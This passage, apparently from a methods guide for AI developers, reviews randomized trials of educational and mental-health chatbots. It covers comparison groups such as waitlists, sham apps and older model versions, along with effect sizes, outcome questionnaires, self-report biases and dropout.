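| Compared with textbooks and notes | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with tutoring limits |
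|---|---|---|
| Practice scores, with help | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam scores, without help | 17% lower | About the same (1% lower) |
| Students' own view of their exam performance | No worse | Better |

A developer that measured only practice scores would have confidently released either chatbot. Asking students how they had done would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the limited chatbot wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

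The plain chatbot lowered scores by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.19 SD. The standard error in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, implies a 95% interval from about 3% to 30% lower, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is not. The interval is wide partly because the researchers randomized whole classes. Students in a class share a teacher and influence one another, so a thousand students in fifty classes provide less information than a thousand assigned individually. With *m* students per class and a correlation of ρ between classmates' scores, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 students per class and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand students would count as about 345.

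In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, five class sessions did not go as assigned, for instance because the laptops arrived late. The researchers rightly analyzed those students in their original arms, an approach called intention-to-treat. This can make the effect look a little smaller, but it keeps the comparison random.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the limited one withheld answers and had the correct solutions. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it may therefore have learned less because they copied answers or because the answers were wrong. A factorial design could have separated these explanations by adding one arm with a chatbot that withheld answers but lacked the solutions, and another with a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to students.

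The researchers favor copying as the explanation. The plain chatbot's logical errors greatly reduced scores on the practice problems where it made them, but did not significantly reduce scores on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?" If copying is the main cause, more accurate models won't solve the problem, and may make it worse by making copying more rewarding.

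Withholding answers prevented a loss in this trial but did not produce a gain, perhaps because four sessions were too few. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen grades spent their remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which also withholds answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons. Mathematics scores rose about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year in the grades that used the platform.

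The tutor may have contributed little. The gain was about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy practice without AI, and students seldom asked the tutor for help. In the second year, 96% of students tried it at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low would have needed an arm that used Khan Academy without the tutor to isolate the tutor's effect.

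In a 2025 trial in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues gave all students in a five-month Python course the same AI tutor. The tutor avoided giving answers until a student had made a serious effort. The researchers randomized only the order of the practice problems. One group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem, based partly on how the student had been talking to the tutor. Students with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI.

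This result is more favorable to personalization than any from the trials on well-being, though here the work was personalized rather than the conversation. The Hechinger Report points out that the students had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. Less motivated students might gain less, particularly if they use a tutor as rarely as the students in Tennessee did.

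## Digital mental health trials and the choice of comparison group

Researchers have run far more trials of mental health apps than of changes to a model's behavior. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 169 app trials with 41,807 participants. These trials mostly test whether an app helps people at all, and the result depends heavily on what the comparison group receives, so a chatbot that looks impressive compared with a waitlist can look no better than average compared with another chatbot.

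### How much people improve by themselves

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed adults who used a generative chatbot designed for mental health. Users answered questionnaires every two weeks for up to six weeks and again at ten weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell, they felt less lonely, and the gains lasted until the final survey. Hull and colleagues call this initial evidence that the chatbot is effective. But everyone in the study used it, so we can't tell whether they would have improved without it.

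They would probably have felt somewhat better. People tend to look for help when they are doing unusually badly, and many bad spells end without treatment, which is known as natural recovery. Scores also go up and down from week to week, and a person is more likely to sign up in a bad week than a good one. The next score will then usually be closer to that person's normal level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a population's average score μ and the spread of its scores stay the same over time, a group that scores *x* today will later average about

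$$\mu + r(x - \mu)$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the population averages 5 points on a depression questionnaire and the correlation over two months is 0.7. People who score 15 when they sign up will average 12 two months later, a fall of 3 points that any app they happened to download could take credit for.

The trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how much people can improve without the treatment being tested. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, depression scores in the Therabot group fell by 6.13 points in four weeks and 7.93 points in eight, on a scale from 0 to 27. Among participants still waiting for the chatbot, they fell by 2.63 and 4.22 points. A study without this comparison group would have reported an improvement of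 almost 8 points, although people without Therabot improved by more than half as much.

*Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* found that app users' symptoms improved by an average of 0.62 SD between the start and end of studies. Most analyses that subtract the improvement in a control group find effects between 0.3 and 0.5 SD. These analyses and the first one cover different studies, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

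### What a waitlist leaves in

The most common comparison group in trials of mental health apps is a waitlist, whose members get the app after the trial. Of the 167 comparison groups that Kraiss and colleagues analyzed, 60 were waitlists, 23 received usual care and 20 received nothing.

For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through social media ads. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for four more. They spent an average of about six hours on it.

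After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 3.5 points more in the Therabot arm. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the effect was roughly 0.58 SD. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.30. These are large effects for a few hours with an app, and missing data can't explain much of them because only seven people withdrew.

Random assignment to a waitlist controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, which affect both arms equally. But people in the Therabot arm also knew they were getting a new treatment, heard from it every day and had reason to hope it would help. These experiences can relieve depression regardless of what the chatbot says. They can also lead people to report less depression than they feel, out of politeness or because they expect to be better. Waitlisted participants had none of these experiences,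 and some may have put off looking for other help because they knew they would get Therabot later.

The Mental Elf criticizes the trial for not being blinded and notes that around 27% of participants were already in other treatment. Trained staff also read Therabot's replies after they were sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most chatbots don't have. Heinz and colleagues themselves recommend an active comparator for future trials, meaning that the control group also gets something to use.

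A trial that compares an app with a waitlist can still find only modest benefits. In the student trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 486 American undergraduates either got Flourish, a well-being app with a generative chatbot, or waited six weeks for it. Students with the app ended up with more positive emotions than those on the waitlist (*d* = 0.33), and did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience and a few other measures. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups. The students weren't patients, so most probably had little depression to reduce.

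The p-values for the six main measures on which the researchers report a significant advantage all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and most of these results would probably lose significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that without an active comparator, some of the effect could come from students feeling supported or wanting to please the research team. In response, they cite students' written comments, 58% of which described better overall well-being. But only students who had the app wrote these comments, and students who were merely pleased to have been given something might write much the same.

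### Six months in Mexico

The strongest evidence for an AI mental health app comes from *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress and gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, which combines an AI chatbot trained in cognitive behavioral therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half got access after six months, so this was also a waitlist trial, though everyone could still see a therapist.

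Averaged over surveys at one, two and six months, mental health was 0.29 SD better in the group with the app. In that group, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% in the other group. Women with the app also slept about 10 minutes longer a night and missed 16% fewer days of work. Angelucci and colleagues had asked 126 economists, mental health experts and other forecasters to predict the results. The experts expected an effect of about 0.12 SD at two months, less than half of what the trial found.

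The researchers took unusual care to check whether participants were just saying what the team hoped to hear. They told a random subset of the women the study's main hypothesis, and this did not make the measured effects larger. The effects were also no larger among women who had seemed more inclined at the start to give socially desirable answers. These results are good evidence against polite exaggeration, but they can't rule out a placebo effect, in which a woman feels and sleeps better because she believes she is finally getting help. After one week, the app's users were already 10 percentage points more likely to report being happy, which could reflect either a fast-acting treatment or a boost from hope.

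A second randomization within the trial compared the full app with a much closer alternative. After three months, the researchers randomly chose which of the app's users would keep full access for another three months and which would keep only the mood diary. Those who kept full access used the app 39% more in total, but the trial detected no additional benefit to their mental health, whereas it had found a benefit of 0.29 SD when it compared the app with waiting.

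Angelucci and colleagues think that women learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app. In support of this, only about 10% of women with access were still opening the app at six months, but women with access were still practicing what it recommended, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines. The result is encouraging for the app, but someone who saw only the second comparison could wrongly conclude that Mindsurf does nothing.

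### When the other arm gets a chatbot too

Few trials compare a therapy chatbot with something people might use instead. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, did so with 147 adults over three weeks. They asked 44 people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that guides users toward small steps they could take to solve a problem. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only answered questionnaires and agreed not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

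On the trial's main depression questionnaire, ChatMind outperformed no intervention by 0.47 SD, and ChatGPT outperformed no intervention by 0.44 SD. The trial therefore provides no evidence that ChatMind's therapy method added anything to an ordinary chatbot. If Kuta and colleagues had left out the ChatGPT arm, readers would naturally have concluded that the method works.

The trial also doesn't show that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. By Lehr's formula, a comparison between arms of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 SD or more, so ChatMind could be moderately better or worse than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues planned the trial as a pilot, with enough people to detect a very large effect of 1.24 SD. The benefit over no intervention is also uncertain. On a second depression questionnaire, the effects were only 0.25 and 0.12 SD, and neither was significant.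 Participants knew which arm they were in, and some came from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

More than a billion people now use AI, so a person on a waitlist in 2026 may well talk to ChatGPT while waiting. If researchers instruct participants to avoid chatbots, they measure the benefit compared with having no AI support, a situation fewer and fewer people are in. If they allow chatbots, the waitlist gradually becomes an active comparator, and the measured effect of a new app may shrink from year to year even if the app gets no worse.

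Two chatbot trials with new mothers used different comparison groups and got very different results. *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports large effects for Woebot, a therapy chatbot, compared with a waitlist. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a trial of another chatbot, Rosie, with 400 pregnant women and new parents, mostly from racial and ethnic minorities. Half got Rosie, and the other half joined a children's book club that sent them a book every month and offered optional contact with the study's staff. A year later, depression was 0.23 points lower in the Rosie group (95% interval −1.05 to 0.59) and anxiety was 0.10 points higher (−0.77 to 0.96). Emergency department visits, sleep and postpartum checkups did not differ significantly either.

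The researchers mention that the book club may itself have helped people, which would hide some of Rosie's benefit. But the comparison group is only one of several explanations. Participants began with a median depression score of 3 out of 27, so most of them couldn't have improved by the 3.5 points that separated Therabot from its waitlist. Rosie also provides health information rather than therapy. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, which reports the pilot study, describes a tool that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. A year is also a long time for any effect to last. The result is a good reason to doubt that a health information chatbot prevents depression in people who mostly don't have it, but it is little evidence about therapy chatbots for depressed mothers.

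### Sham apps

Drug trials control for the effects of hope and attention by giving the comparison group a pill that looks the same but contains no drug. The equivalent for an app is a digital placebo, or sham app. It should look as professional as the real app, take as much time, send as many notifications and come with the same promises, but leave out whatever is supposed to help users. If participants can't tell which app they have, both groups should be equally hopeful and equally inclined to exaggerate their improvement.

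A large Norwegian trial will use this design to compare two apps with a matched placebo app among 1,000 people, according to its protocol, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*. The protocol argues that most existing trials can't separate the effect of an app's content from the effects of using something digital and expecting it to work. If the researchers divide participants equally among the three arms, each comparison will be able to detect a difference of about 0.22 SD, which is enough to confirm an effect as large as Mindsurf's but not one half that size.

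A sham app that has no effect is hard to make. Even a mood diary may help, because tracking one's moods is a standard part of cognitive behavioral therapy. Kraiss and colleagues count such self-monitoring among the elements that may make apps work, and they found it in 21 of the 167 comparison groups. A mildly helpful sham makes the real app look less effective than it is, while an obviously useless one can make it look more effective, because participants will guess that they have the fake. Researchers can check for such guessing by asking participants at the end which app they think they had.

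The difficulty is worse for a chatbot because nobody knows which part of a conversation helps the user. A sham chatbot that listens politely and asks how the user feels may already provide much of what people value in the real one, but users won't mistake a chatbot that talks about the weather for therapy. Luettgau and colleagues' hobby conversations, for example, were a good control for the time people spent chatting, but participants were unlikely to expect them to solve a personal problem.

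A sham also isn't always the right comparator. If an app makes a woman less depressed by giving her hope, a health ministry deciding whether to offer the app or nothing should count that benefit. For that decision, a waitlist trial makes nearly the right comparison, as long as the improvement people report is real. A sham trial tests whether the therapy itself works, which matters to someone who wants to improve it or who could provide hope more cheaply.

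### Pooled results by comparator

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the precise ones. Most meta-analyses of apps and chatbots combine trials with different comparison groups. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, from April 2026, pooled 17 app trials with all kinds of control groups and found a benefit of 0.46 SD. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an average benefit of 0.30 SD in 14 trials of generative chatbots, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.59.

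The results behind that average vary widely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67 SD, a range that includes both serious harm and very large benefit. They judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias. The trials also have little in common. Besides the Therabot trial, they include one in which ChatGPT answered patients' questions about anesthesia before surgery and others that used chatbots to reduce students' anxiety about speaking English.

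Two reviews separate their results by comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers trials with university students. In two of these trials, the comparison group used ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* (2024) gives a similar breakdown for mindfulness apps. In the table, positive numbers favor the newer chatbot or the app.

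| Intervention | Comparator | Effect on depression (SD) | Effect on anxiety (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for students | Waitlist or another inactive or low-intensity control | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Chatbots for students | ELIZA | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |
| Mindfulness apps for young people | No app | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.60) |
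| Mindfulness apps for young people | Active control | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) | 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.50) |

The estimates are all lower with the more demanding comparator, as expected. But each row is an average of only two to four trials, and the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the differences. Both ELIZA trials tested the same scripted chatbot, MYLO, so they don't show how a modern generative model would compare.

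Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not clearly find it. Effects were 0.20 SD larger in trials with a passive control, but the standard error was 0.25, so the true difference could be zero or much larger. They excluded every trial in which the control group used a chatbot, which is the comparison most relevant to a developer. They also counted routine care as an active control, although it gives participants nothing new. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, a 2026 review in which 35% of studies had active controls, uses the label in the same way. The difference between trials with "active" and "passive" controls can therefore look small because many active controls provide little more than passive ones.

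Pooled estimates also depend on which trials are included. In contrast to Shao and colleagues, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, found almost no effect on anxiety in eight trials (0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.15), although it found an effect of 0.40 SD on depression. Because these estimates vary so much, no single pooled figure is a reliable guide to the effect of a developer's own chatbot.

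### When the comparator is the old model

When a company updates a chatbot, the right comparison group is usually people using the old model rather than people with no chatbot, because users would keep the old model if the update weren't released. The effects of whatever the two versions share, including most of their helpfulness and the comfort of having something to talk to, cancel out in this comparison.

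The difference between an updated model and the old one will usually be small. Suppose a chatbot improves depression by 0.30 SD compared with a waitlist, and an update makes it a fifth more effective. The new model will beat the old one by 0.06 SD. By Lehr's formula, a trial needs about 180 people per arm to detect the chatbot's original benefit and about 4,400 per arm, or 25 times as many, to detect the improvement from the update. Adjusting for people's starting scores, as Kirk and colleagues did, would reduce both numbers but not the ratio. If the update affects only one user in ten, the average improvement falls to 0.006 SD and the required sample grows a hundredfold.

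Comparing each version of a model with its own waitlist is a less precise way to measure the difference between versions than comparing them directly. Suppose the old model beat a waitlist by 0.30 SD last year, the new one beats a waitlist by 0.40 SD this year, and each trial had 500 people per arm. The apparent gain of 0.10 SD has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.28. A direct comparison of the two models with the same 2,000 people would give an interval half as wide. People also weren't randomized between the two trials, so this year's participants may be more depressed, and more of those on this year's waitlist may be talking to some other chatbot.

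Few trials directly compare two versions of a chatbot. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, note that few studies have compared scripted chatbots with language-model ones. Woebot's maker ran one, in which 160 people used either a generative or a rules-based version for two weeks. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe it as an exploratory study of safety and user experience. That aim is sensible for a trial with 80 people per arm, which could reliably detect only symptom differences of about 0.45 SD or more. Replacing a script with a language model is also a much bigger change than most updates.

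To learn whether either version is better for people than no chatbot, a developer would need a third arm with no chatbot. For a new therapy app, that arm can be a waitlist, as in Kuta and colleagues' trial. People already use general assistants like ChatGPT, so researchers would have to ask some of them to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did. The developer could include this arm in one large trial every year or so, and compare new versions only with old ones in between.

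## Choosing and reading outcome measures

Most results in the well-being trials are differences in questionnaire scores. A developer planning such a trial needs a questionnaire whose scores could plausibly be affected by the change in the model, and needs to know how large a difference in scores would matter to people. The developer should also measure something besides participants' opinions of how they are doing, because people can be badly wrong about what AI has done for them.

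### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What people report | Range | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | How often in the past two weeks they had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep or suicidal thoughts | 0 to 27, higher is worse | 10 for at least moderate depression |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | How often they had each of seven symptoms, such as worry they couldn't control | 0 to 21, higher is worse | 10 for at least moderate anxiety |
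| WHO-5 (well-being) | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life | 0 to 100, higher is better | Below 50 for poor well-being |
| UCLA loneliness scale, 8-item version | How often they feel isolated, left out or short of company | 1 to 4 (average answer), higher is worse | No standard one |
| Emotional dependence on AI | How much they need the chatbot, and how upset they are without it | 1 to 5, higher is worse | No standard one |

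Researchers have tested the PHQ-9 most thoroughly as a screening tool. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that compared it with diagnostic interviews. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of people with major depression, but 14% of people without it also scored that high. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, about 214 would score 10 or more, and most of those 214 would not have major depression. In trial reports, "moderate depression" usually refers to a score rather than a diagnosis.

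Trials also use the PHQ-9 to measure change. It works poorly for people who already score close to zero, like most participants in the Rosie trial. The WHO-5 suits them better, since its items describe feeling well and most people have some room to improve. It also responds to treatment. In the Mexican trial of the Mindsurf app, Angelucci and colleagues found that women with access to the app scored 5.3 points higher on the WHO-5.

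Scales of dependence on AI are much newer, and it isn't yet clear what score predicts trouble in someone's life. On the scale in the table, which Fang and colleagues used in their ChatGPT trial, participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 at the first measurement, so a safer model could hardly have lowered their scores. The researchers took that measurement after participants had used the chatbot for a week, and by adjusting for it they may have removed from their results any dependence that developed during that week.

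### How much change a patient would notice

The minimal important difference is the smallest difference in a score that patients consider important. In *How much change is enough?* (2022), Kounali, Button and colleagues estimated it by interviewing 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. At each interview, patients filled in questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than at the last one. Moderately ill patients were more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same once their PHQ-9 score had fallen by about 1.7 points, or their GAD-7 score by about 1.5. Among those who felt better, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 21%.

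Other researchers require a larger improvement. *Effectiveness of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Telephone Support*, a trial with chest pain patients, used a threshold of 3 points or 20% on the PHQ-9. *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, a protocol for a trial with depressed adolescents, requires 5 points on the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. A teenager whose score fell by 4 points would count as improved under the first threshold but not the second.

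The threshold also depends on who judges the improvement. In *Assessment of minimum clinically important difference in symptoms and functionality*, a study of Japanese patients with depression, the thresholds for daily functioning and quality of life were almost twice as high when patients judged the improvement as when their doctors did.

On a scale with an SD of 5.5 points, an effect of 0.3 SD is about 1.7 points. Mindsurf had almost exactly this effect, lowering PHQ-8 scores by 1.6 points. This is close to Kounali and colleagues' threshold for a benefit that a person would just notice, but it doesn't show that the typical woman could notice a benefit, because the threshold is for a change in one person and 1.6 points is a difference between two averages. Every woman might have improved by 1.6 points, or a third of them by 5 points and the rest not at all.

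Looking at individual scores doesn't settle the question, because a person's answers vary even when their depression doesn't. Reliable change is the smallest change in one person's score that is unlikely to be measurement error:

$$1.96 \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between two sets of answers from people whose condition has not changed. *Effect of depression screening on future depressive symptoms* gives an *r* of 0.84 for the PHQ-9. With an SD of 5.5, reliable change is about 6 points. Someone whose score falls by 2 points may well feel better, but a researcher who sees only the two scores can't distinguish that improvement from noise. An average over a thousand people can reveal a much smaller change because most of the errors cancel.

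### Why a small average can matter

The Mindsurf result sounds more impressive when reported as the share of women with at least moderate depression (50% with the app, 62% without), but this is the same result in another form. The women without the app averaged 11.8, so many were only a point or two above the cut-off of 10. If scores are roughly normally distributed and every woman's score fell by 1.6 points, the share at or above the cut-off would drop from 63% to 51%. A developer can make a small shift look large by choosing a cut-off near the middle of the scores.

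Small shifts can still be valuable when they reach many people. Among a million people with scores like those of the Mexican women, an improvement of 0.05 SD, or about 0.3 points, would move about 19,000 below the cut-off. If everyone improved equally, nobody would notice, and most of those 19,000 would have gone from 10 to 9. The same average could come from 55,000 people improving by 5 points each, which many of them would notice. Either result would be worth having if the change costs almost nothing, but a harm of the same size would be just as easy to miss.

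### Biases in what people report

People who know they have a new treatment, as in the waitlist trials, can give inflated answers out of hope or politeness. A developer comparing two versions of a model can reduce both biases by not telling users which version is new. This matters more for an update than for a new therapy app, because an update's true effect is smaller. If telling users that a version is "better for your well-being" raised their reported well-being by 0.1 SD, the announcement would probably have a larger effect than most updates.

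Repeating a questionnaire may also change the answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes initial elevation, in which people give higher scores early in a study than later for no apparent reason. Four studies found it for negative moods, with small to medium effects. Among Kounali and colleagues' patients, scores fell somewhat even in those who said they felt the same. However, *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no systematic rise or fall when people reported their feelings repeatedly for a week.

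In a randomized trial such a fall cancels out if both arms answer the questions equally often. An app can upset this balance. Mindsurf includes a mood diary and self-assessment tools, so women who had it may have had more practice with such questions than women who didn't.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge AI's effect on them even when they aren't trying to please anyone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it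 had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers had some ability to judge time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later recorded. Those times were also self-reported, since the programmers logged their own hours while recording their screens. They could report how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which they had never observed.

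Chatbot users have the same difficulty if a developer asks them, "Has this made you less lonely?" It is better to ask everyone in both arms how lonely they are now and compare the arms.

METR (2026) published a follow-up with newer tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, which it thinks was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Models have improved so much since the first trial that the slowdown it measured is no guide to the effect of current tools. The first trial's more lasting finding is the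 gap between what programmers believed about their speed and what was measured, though it comes from only 16 people.

In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier trial.

Self-reports can also miss a real benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher than the others but rated their own knowledge no higher. In the Turkish mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who used a plain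 chatbot learned less without realizing it. Because errors occur in both directions, a developer can't correct for them by assuming that people always overstate the benefit.

### Sleep, work, exams and medical records

Some self-reports depend less on opinion than others. To measure sleep, Angelucci and colleagues asked the women when they had gone to bed and when they got up, and calculated the time between. They cite earlier research in which reported time in bed closely matched readings from a motion sensor, while people's own estimates of how long they slept were too high. Days of missed work are also fairly easy to count. But a woman who wants to seem better can still adjust either answer.

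Reaction times are harder to fake than self-reports. The researchers had women name the colors of emotional and neutral words as quickly as possible, and they cite the results as evidence that the women weren't just exaggerating the app's benefits. This evidence is weak, because women with the app were about 2% faster on emotional words after one month but not significantly different at two and six months. A person can become less depressed without naming colors any faster, but the case that the app's benefits last still depends on what the women reported.

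Exams measure learning more directly, but they need supervision. Contractor and Reyes found that students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and this rule-breaking may account for about a fifth of their advantage on it. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the advantage was 0.21 SD and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Records of how much care people receive can be hard to interpret. In Mexico, 15% of women without the app had seen a therapist in the past month, and access to the app raised that share by 5 percentage points. Angelucci and colleagues consider this a benefit, because the app may have made therapy easier to seek or more useful. Someone who saw only the clinics' records might have concluded that the app was making women worse. A model that urges people in crisis to get help will probably also increase hospital visits at first.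 A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether more care would be a good sign, and measure symptoms as well.

Hospital records don't depend on a patient's memory or mood, and they can cover people who stop answering surveys. But few people go to the hospital during a trial. If 1% of participants would normally be admitted over six months, detecting a fall to 0.8% would take about 36,000 people per arm.

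### Why researchers name one outcome in advance

If a change has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The outcomes in a real trial overlap, since depressed people also tend to be anxious and lonely, so the true chance is usually lower, though still well above 5%. Researchers avoid the problem by naming one primary outcome before they see any results. "Depression" isn't specific enough, because two questionnaires at three follow-ups provide six chances to find an effect. In the ChatMind trial, the benefit looked about twice as large on one depression questionnaire as on the other. A registration should therefore specify the questionnaire, the date and which arms the researchers will compare.

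A developer that wants to test all 20 outcomes can instead use a significance threshold of 0.25% for each, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive to about 5%. It then needs nearly twice the sample to detect an effect of a given size. It can also combine related outcomes. Angelucci and colleagues registered mental health as their primary family of outcomes and merged depression, anxiety, stress and well-being into one index. But an index may show no change if its components move in opposite directions, for example when a model makes people less anxious but lonelier.

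Researchers can still report outcomes they didn't register, as long as they label them as unregistered. For example, women with Mindsurf were 3 percentage points more likely to be working for pay, but Angelucci and colleagues had not specified this outcome in advance, so the result is a hypothesis for another trial to test.

### Counting people who get worse

An average can hide people who get worse, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a rise in a person's score counts as deterioration, and report how many people in each arm reach it. Luettgau and colleagues did this with two-question versions of the depression and anxiety scales, counting anyone whose score rose by at least 2 points.

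Counts of people who got worse are only informative when compared between arms, because measurement error alone will make about 2.5% of people appear to get worse by more than the reliable-change threshold. Detecting a rise in deterioration from 7% to 9% takes about 2,900 people per arm, so a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss it.

Questionnaires also leave out harms such as a lost job or a broken relationship. Researchers have to ask about those separately, with the same questions at the same times in both arms. If only chatbot users have a button for reporting problems, the chatbot will look more harmful than it is. In the chest pain trial, the researchers considered the risk of serious harm low and did not systematically collect data on adverse events. They did contact anyone whose PHQ-9 score suggested severe depression or who gave the highest answer to the question about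 suicidal thoughts. This helped protect participants, but it did not measure how many harms occurred in each arm.

Even the choice between the PHQ-9 and PHQ-8 affects which harms a trial can detect, since only the PHQ-9 asks about suicidal thoughts. Researchers often choose the PHQ-8 because they have no staff ready to respond when someone reports such thoughts. For a trial of how a model treats people in distress, it would be better to use the PHQ-9 and hire the staff.

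## Dropout and non-use

Even a well-chosen questionnaire provides no data on people who have stopped answering it. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) argued that in any trial of a health website or app, a substantial share of participants will drop out of the study or stop using the product, because they can leave easily and nobody supervises them as closely as patients in a drug trial.

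When participants stop answering the study's questions, researchers lose their outcome data, and the comparison between arms may become biased. The comparison stays fair if participants stop using the product but keep answering. The trial then shows how receiving the product affects people when many of them abandon it, as a developer would also see after a launch.

Many people who stop using a product stay in the study about it, although Eysenbach expected those who lose interest in the product to lose interest in the study too. In an early trial of MoodGYM, an online program for depression, 41 of 182 participants (22.5%) finished all five modules, while 74.7% answered questions after six weeks, so at least half of the participants answered without having finished the program. Among 19,607 people who used MoodGYM outside a trial, 0.5% finished it.

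### How many people leave

Liu, Torous and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. According to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025), 18.6% of participants were missing at the end of treatment and 28.4% at later follow-up. The researchers say these rates are similar to dropout in trials of face-to-face therapy (about 17%) and drugs (15 to 30%). *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (2024) gives almost the same rates for chatbots, while Kraiss and colleagues found somewhat higher rates in their 169 app trials.

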